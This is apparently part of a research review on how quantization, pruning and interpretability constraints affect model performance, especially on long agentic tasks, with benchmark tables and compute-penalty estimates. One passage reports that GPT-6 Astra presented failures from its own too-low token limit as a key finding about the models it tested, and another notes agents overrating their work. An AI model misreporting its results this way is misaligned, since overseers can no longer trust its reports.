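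The two studies also measure different kinds of knowledge. Trivia requires the model to produce an obscure name, while MMLU requires it to recognise an answer that may follow from widely taught material. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds in more than 35 compressed models. Scores on a broad Chinese exam usually fell less than scores on questions about particular people and characters, and pruning widened the gap. The in-context tests of Jin and colleagues needed only short answers, so they provide little evidence about solutions that run to many steps. Compression can damage recall of obscure facts and long written reasoning before it damages common knowledge and short in-context tasks.

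Two other studies from 2026 found that perplexity tracks performance on some kinds of task but not others. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed models for use in finance and found that perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification but not for questions that need calculation. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on numerical questions, and models pruned with Wanda kept much of their classification ability but lost most of their numerical ability. Wikipedia contains little calculation, so loss on worked numerical answers might have ranked the methods better. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) likewise found that accuracy follows perplexity on tasks that reward fluent text, but not on reasoning tasks. A developer who reports only the usual perplexity would miss this difference between tasks.

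### Harder problems at lower precision

Reasoning models write long solutions before they answer, so rounding errors have more chances to affect the answer. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, most of which had learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. With 4-bit weights, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version lost 0.8 points on average over five benchmarks. With 3-bit weights, it lost 3.2 points, and the smallest model lost more than 10.

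They conclude that quantization lowers scores more on harder tasks. When they stored the 32B model's weights, activations and cached intermediate results in 4 bits, its score fell by 4.2 points on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and by 1.4 on MATH-500, but didn't change on GSM8K. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult programming problems, didn't change either, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the losses.

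Parameter penalties, calculated the same way as for MONET, give a fairer comparison than raw points. The next table lists them for the 14B model with 3-bit weights.

| Benchmark | 7B original | 14B original | 14B, 3-bit AWQ | Penalty | 14B, 3-bit GPTQ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.4 | 93.9 | 92.6 | 1.4 | 93.4 | 1.1 |
| AIME | 45.0 | 55.8 | 47.5 | 1.7 | 52.5 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 1.6 | 61.1 | 1.1 |
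| LiveCodeBench | 35.5 | 51.5 | 44.8 | 1.3 | 43.7 | 1.4 |

(MATH-500 is missing because both originals score 94.6%.)

With AWQ, the model loses 8.3 points on AIME and 1.3 on GSM8K, but the penalties are similar, at 1.7 and 1.4, because smaller uncompressed models also lose far more on AIME than on GSM8K. LiveCodeBench has the smallest penalty with AWQ and the largest with GPTQ, so these figures don't identify an ability that 3-bit weights harm most. The figures are rough because AIME has 120 problems here and the 7B model started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

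There is a clearer exception at a harsher setting, with weights, activations and cache all in 4 bits. The 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 35.5% to 14.6%, below the 16.0% of the uncompressed 1.5B model, which is a parameter penalty of over 4.6. Yet the same compressed model scored 90.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, almost as high as before compression. The case may not be typical, because Liu and colleagues found extreme values in this model's attention layers that make it unusually hard to quantize.

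Pruned reasoning models show a similar pattern in raw scores. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), one pruned model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. It also generated 799 tokens of reasoning on GSM8K instead of 386.

Many failures of pruned and quantized models occur because the model doesn't stop reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines how pruned models do on problems that the original model had solved. At the higher of two sparsity levels, a pruned model still solved 68% of those from the harder part of MATH-500, 56% of those from AIME and 38% of those from LiveCodeBench. On another 38% of the LiveCodeBench problems, its reasoning never ended. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of failures, a quantized model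 had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Its predictions differed most from the original's at words such as "Wait" and "But", which start a new line of reasoning. These words are a small share of all tokens, so errors on them could easily have little effect on the average loss.

### Tool use, planning and realistic applications

*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACBench, which tests 15 models on several kinds of agentic task. In its main result, 4-bit quantization lowered scores by 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow planning, and by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The tool-use test scores separate steps, such as choosing a tool, and the planning test compares a proposed sequence of steps with a reference. The long-output test requires the model to answer many GSM8K problems in a single response.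 The last two columns are averages over five sets of interactive tasks, including text adventures and simulated science experiments.

| Version | Tool use | Planning | GSM8K, long output | Applications, progress | Applications, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 44 | 61.3 | 26.5 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 70.1 | 46 | 52.7 | 26.6 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.0 | 44 | 47.5 | 24.0 | 7.7 |
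| 50% pruned, Wanda | 62.3 | 46 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% pruned, SparseGPT | 62.2 | 46 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Two of every four weights pruned, Wanda | 53.1 | 46 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

GPTQ lowers this model's average progress on applications by about 10%, while AWQ doesn't lower it at all. Scores on individual task sets changed a lot in both directions. AWQ, for example, raised progress on text adventures from 8% to 20% and lowered it on science experiments from 27% to 17%. Each set has only 20 to 90 tasks, so some of this variation is noise.

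Pruning has a clearer effect. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, progress falls by 29% and completed tasks by 58%, as one would expect if errors add up over a long task. The planning score never falls, even for a model that can no longer complete any of the applications, so the planning benchmark evidently doesn't measure whether a model can carry out its plan.

Output length seems to matter even when the problems are similar. Qwen2.5-7B pruned to 50% with Wanda kept 87% of its unpruned GSM8K score in von Rad and colleagues' tests (75.8% against 86.7%), but only 57% in Dong and colleagues' long-output test. The two teams' set-ups differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the effect of length.

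A model's total score can also stay the same while its behavior changes. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) counted individual answers from compressed mixture-of-experts models and found that many had switched between right and wrong even when the net change was small. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the final scores of 4-bit coding agents can hide changes in how the agents use tools and how they fail.

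### Recovery training and calibration

Most of these models had no training after compression, so their scores include damage that further training could repair. The depth-pruned Minitron model, which was trained after compression, has nearly the same MMLU score as the original but only 39% of its GSM8K score. Recovery training can therefore restore exam knowledge while leaving a large deficit in mathematics, which a team would miss if it checked only MMLU.

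The two Minitron versions had the same kind of recovery training, but the depth version scores 2.9 points higher on MMLU and 21.7 points lower on GSM8K, as one would expect if reasoning depends on the number of layers. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that deleting 10% to 20% of a model's individual weights left its written reasoning largely intact, but removing one or two whole layers, at most 7% of the parameters, did much more harm.

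Reasoning appears fragile in pruned models partly because of the calibration data. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) found that Qwen3-1.7B solved none of the MATH-500 problems when pruned to 40% sparsity with general web text as calibration data. Calibrating on the model's own written reasoning preserved much of its accuracy, though code remained very sensitive to pruning. Von Rad and colleagues improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50% in the same way. These results suggest that the order in which abilities fail depends partly on how the model is pruned.

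### From compressed models to sparse training

We can't yet check whether models trained with sparse weights lose abilities in the same order as compressed models, because there are no matched task scores for the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues. The mixture-of-experts and compression results agree that mathematics and code can get worse by more than the loss would lead us to expect. They differ on factual recall, probably because extra experts add room to store facts and pruning removes it. Weight sparsity also reduces this room, so weight-sparse models may plausibly be weak on obscure facts.

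The analogy is limited because training a model under a constraint is very different from imposing the constraint afterwards. When Jin and colleagues pruned LLaMA-13B to 90% sparsity, its perplexity rose from 6.6 to 822, making the model useless. However, Gao and colleagues trained working models with 99.9% of the weights at zero. A model trained this way can adapt to its few connections, so different abilities could suffer than in a pruned model.

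Pruning or quantizing a model doesn't make it readable. A neuron with 4,096 inputs that loses half its connections to pruning still has about 2,000, far too many for a person to trace, and quantization doesn't remove any connections.

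## Agentic and commercially important tasks

AI companies increasingly compete on agentic tasks, such as repairing a large program or completing a freelance project, in which a model takes many dependent steps before anyone judges the result. The papers on weight-sparse transformers, MoE-X, MONET and Steerling-8B give no results for agentic coding, long tool use or paid work. The evidence on whether a constrained model would lose the most performance on such tasks is therefore indirect. It comes mainly from ordinary models and from pruned agents, which completed far fewer tasks than the unpruned originals.

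### How small errors compound

A task with many steps, like an answer with many tokens, is fragile if a single error ruins it. If the model gets each of $t$ independent steps right with probability $p$, it succeeds at the task with probability $p^t$. The table compares two levels of reliability.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
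| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 24.8% | 25.2 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 4.7 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the horizon length, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is about 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 34 if each is 98% reliable, so doubling a small error rate roughly halves the horizon.

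Such a difference can be easy to miss in the pretraining loss, which also averages over the tokens that don't decide a step. If one token in a hundred is decisive and its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the average loss rises by 0.0001 nats. If loss follows a power law in training compute with exponent 0.060, that rise from a loss of 3.00 nats is equivalent to cutting compute by less than 0.1%.

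But compounding alone doesn't make the compute penalty larger on long tasks. An ordinary model with 98% reliability per step would match the constrained model in every row of the table, so the penalty is the same for a task of one step as for one of 300. The penalty is larger on long tasks only if the constraint makes individual steps less reliable than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, or makes errors accumulate differently.

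### Long-horizon execution

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors accumulate in practice, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, so the models must have become less accurate over successive turns.

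To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy fell below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so the length of the text caused part of the drop. Larger models were just as prone to repeat their mistakes, but models trained to reason before answering were not.

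Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors were independent, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 would have per-step accuracies of about 99.84% and 99.97%, so a short benchmark would hardly distinguish them.

In tests by Sinha and colleagues, larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge. A readable model that behaves like a smaller ordinary one should therefore last fewer turns. They suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits whose errors partly cancel. If that is right, weight sparsity could be unusually harmful to long tasks, because a model with few connections may have little room for duplicate circuits. But they tested only ordinary models,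 and imitating redundancy by combining several outputs from a smaller model didn't produce the same gains.

### Repair, dependence and delay

Agents can often notice and fix their errors, which the simple formula does not allow for. Suppose an agent repairs 80% of its mistakes. A model with 99% per-step reliability then makes one lasting error in 500 steps and completes 82% of 100-step tasks, while a model with 98% reliability makes one in 250 and completes 67%. Without repair, the first model would be almost three times as likely as the second to succeed; with repair, it is only 1.2 times as likely. Its horizon is still twice as long, because repair multiplies both horizons by five. If the constraint also made the second model worse at spotting mistakes, so that it repaired only 60% of them, its success rate would fall to 45%.

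Developers can add error correction from outside the agent. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described a setup in which a second agent reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The team added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved results.

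*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

The steps of a real task are not independent either. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs run the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the human had needed, whereas agents should do worst on the longest projects if errors simply compounded. Current agents can fail to transcribe music that a professional transcribes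 quickly, but they finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

This is good evidence that a missing skill can matter more than length, at least across such varied work. It is weaker evidence about compounding within one kind of task, because the hours a task takes a human are a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. The Center for AI Safety notes that longer tasks are harder for models in some domains, including coding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) likewise reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Compounding would produce a growing lead in scores even without a growing compute penalty.

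If a constraint reduced a model's time horizon by a constant fraction, it would delay the developer by a constant amount as long as progress stayed steady. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, defines the time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On software tasks, that horizon was then doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a constraint that halves the horizon puts its developer about seven months behind, whether the frontier is at one hour or one week. Faster progress would shorten the delay. By November 2026, METR was warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, so nobody can convert a lost fraction of the horizon into months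 with much confidence.

Delays of this size already exist between ordinary models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with public weights scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. But a steady delay need not mean a steady loss of revenue, because if customers for the hardest work buy only the best model available, a developer who is always seven months behind might never win them.

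### Benchmark indices and real work

Results for the leading models of late 2026 show how well a summary score predicts performance on work tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, contains 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and software engineering.

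| Models compared | Epoch's benchmark index | Tests of work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Joint first in October | About 21% each on the Remote Labor Index |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 164 and 166 | 65% each on Epoch's own tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly level | 82% and 65% on Epoch's own tasks; 16.4% and 19.3% on GDPx |

The index is a good guide in the first two rows but fails in the third. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a gap of 17 points between two models that the index scores about equally. No model met the employee standard on any task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) then found the two models in the opposite order on its own benchmark. Tests of realistic work can evidently disagree with each other as much as with the index.

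This is partly because the tests cover different work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences largely disappear in the overall figures. The work tests also have flaws. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, so a few of them can change the average a lot. On GDPx, safety filters blocked some answers from both leading models, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

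Differences in spending limits and token prices further complicate the comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index at high effort, about twice Opus 5.5's score. In the July round, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, but the spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. The higher limit partly reflects Fable 5's higher price per token.

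The table shows that a readable model could match an ordinary one on standard benchmarks and still be well behind it on some kinds of work. It can't show that a loss penalty would fail to predict agentic work, because none of its models is constrained and it reports a benchmark index instead of pretraining loss. The models also differ in data, size and later training, which a comparison between a readable model and its unconstrained counterpart would hold fixed.

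The measurement has to be a careful one, too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, it reported 17.9% and 18.8%, while human judges had accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. By the human count Opus was a third better, and by the automated count only 5% better. A team that relied on such a judge could therefore underestimate a penalty badly. (The human figures rest on small numbers too: they correspond to 15 and 20 projects out of 240.)

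### Training after pretraining

After pretraining a commercial model, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Guide Labs took Steerling-8B through pretraining and mid-training, and the technical report describes no reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or tool use. Steerling-8B's low coding scores are therefore a poor guide to how it would do after the training that ordinary coding agents receive.

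*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this stage can change. It tested models on questions that require combining several dates or events. A question counted only if the model reliably knew each fact under several wordings and could answer each part separately, so any remaining failure was a failure to combine known facts.

| Model | Main method of later training | Facts known reliably | Failures when combining two facts |
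|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 87.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 89.9% | 12% |
| DeepHermes-3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 47% |

The three models know almost the same number of facts but differ greatly in how well they combine them. Their failure rates at combining facts come from only 17 to 25 questions per model, and the models were pretrained differently. A second experiment avoids the difference in pretraining by starting from one model. Reinforcement learning cut that model's failure rate on four-fact questions by 45 to 62 points, while its knowledge of the separate facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The gains carried over only weakly to chains of facts longer than those in the training set.

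Models with equal pretraining loss can thus become agents of very different ability, depending on how their developers train them next. The effect of an interpretability penalty depends on whether a constrained model gains as much from the same later training as its unconstrained twin. It might gain less, because in a common training method the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between them, so it learns nothing when every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per group, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 56% of groups, while one that solves it 0.5% of the time does so in only 8%. A constraint that makes hard problems slightly harder could therefore remove most of the model's training signal on them.

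The developer can partly make up for this by starting with easier problems. But if the unconstrained twin starts on hard problems right away, the constrained model still takes longer to reach them. Later training could also change what the readable parts of a model represent. A developer who kept enforcing the constraint would be training the model on two objectives at once.

### The cost of each token

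When an interpretability constraint makes each token slower or more expensive to generate, the total penalty grows with the number of tokens an agent writes. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2 led the firm's index, but it wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model, and each task took about 45 minutes and cost $26.54.

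If prices rose in proportion to compute, a 3% overhead per token, like that of Steerling's concept module, would raise the cost of such a task to about $27. A hundredfold overhead, the lower end of the range for weight-sparse transformers, would raise it to more than $2,600. (The 3% compares models of the same size and the hundredfold figure compares models of the same loss, so the two don't rank the designs fairly.)

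A penalty in training compute doesn't always carry over to running costs. If a developer makes up a tenfold penalty by training on ten times as much text, the model stays the same size and each token costs the same as before. If the developer instead splits the extra compute evenly between more text and a larger model, the model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and the same task would cost about $84. The two readable models could have the same loss and the same scores but very different running costs.

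On a fixed budget, a higher cost per token makes an agent less capable. An agent whose tokens cost twice as much can write half as many before it reaches its limit, which means less reasoning or fewer rounds with a critic. Short multiple-choice tests don't show this effect because the model writes almost nothing. The higher cost is probably the strongest reason to expect a larger penalty on agentic tasks, since it would lower ability even without any special damage to reasoning.

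### Buyers and revenue

Not every buyer wants the most capable model. Kan and colleagues argue that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and O'Shei recommends calling such models only when cheaper ones fail. A readable model could compete for the rest of the work, but it would need some advantage besides price because it would be competing with cheap ordinary models.

For any output, Steerling-8B can show which words of the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed and which training documents are similar. A user can then turn a concept up or down without retraining. These explanations could be worth money where people have to check the work. Hong and colleagues point out that even outputs that meet two-thirds of Epoch's criteria need a person to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 and checking costs $30. An agent that gives no explanations and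 is right 90% of the time earns an average of $60 per task. If explanations cut the cost of checking to $15, an agent that provides them earns $65 even if it is right only 80% of the time. Whether explanations would save that much time is unknown, and misleading ones could slow checking down.

The mix of work a company sells also changes the size of its penalty. Since compute penalties are ratios, it makes sense to average their logarithms:

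$$\log P = \sum_t w_t \log P_t$$

$P_t$ is the penalty on task $t$, and $w_t$ is that task's share of revenue. The table uses invented figures for one readable model and two companies that might adopt it.

| Kind of task | Compute penalty | Revenue share, help-desk company | Revenue share, coding company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 1.5 | 70% | 10% |
| Drafting documents | 3 | 20% | 20% |
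| Long coding projects | 10 | 10% | 70% |
| **Overall penalty** | | **2.1** | **6.5** |

Pretraining loss uses a third set of weights, the share of each kind of text in the sample, and these shares have no particular connection with what customers pay for. Kan and colleagues faced the same choice of weights when they designed GDPx. They left out government and real estate because they think frontier models will have most of their impact elsewhere, and they criticise benchmarks that choose fields by share of the economy.

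Even the right average can misstate lost revenue, because customers often keep doing the work themselves until a model's results reach some standard. Epoch's staff dropped chart-making from their test once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and they now partly automate that step. A model slightly below the standard would have saved them much less work. A small compute penalty that is the same for every task could therefore remove most of the revenue from one task and none from another.

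### Whether agentic tasks would suffer most

Constrained models would probably lose more points on long agentic tasks than on short tests, unless the tasks are so hard that constrained and unconstrained models both nearly always fail. Compounding errors are enough to produce this pattern, and the pruned agents show it too. It is much less certain that the compute penalty would also be larger on long agentic tasks.

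The case for a larger penalty is strongest for designs that limit the computation behind each token. At equal loss, very sparse mixture-of-experts models did worse at mathematics and code, and agents depend on both. If each token also took more compute to generate, the model could do less reasoning on the same compute budget. A weaker starting point could also reduce what the model learns from reinforcement learning, and these effects would multiply.

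However, if the reliability of each step depends only on loss, the penalty is the same at every task length, and correcting mistakes along the way narrows even the difference in scores. A module placed just before the output, like Steerling's, doesn't change attention or most of the other computation, and it adds little to the price per token. There is no particular reason to expect it to harm performance on agentic tasks more than it harms prediction, although its effect on later training is untested.

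Researchers could begin to test whether the penalty grows with task length without building a commercial agent. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues is simple enough for fairly small models, and MONET already has ordinary counterparts at three sizes. If a MONET model and an ordinary model with equal loss were equally accurate on the first turn, but MONET's accuracy fell faster over the next ten turns, that would be direct evidence that the penalty grows. The existing weight-sparse transformers have such short context windows that the task's dictionary would have to be very short for them.
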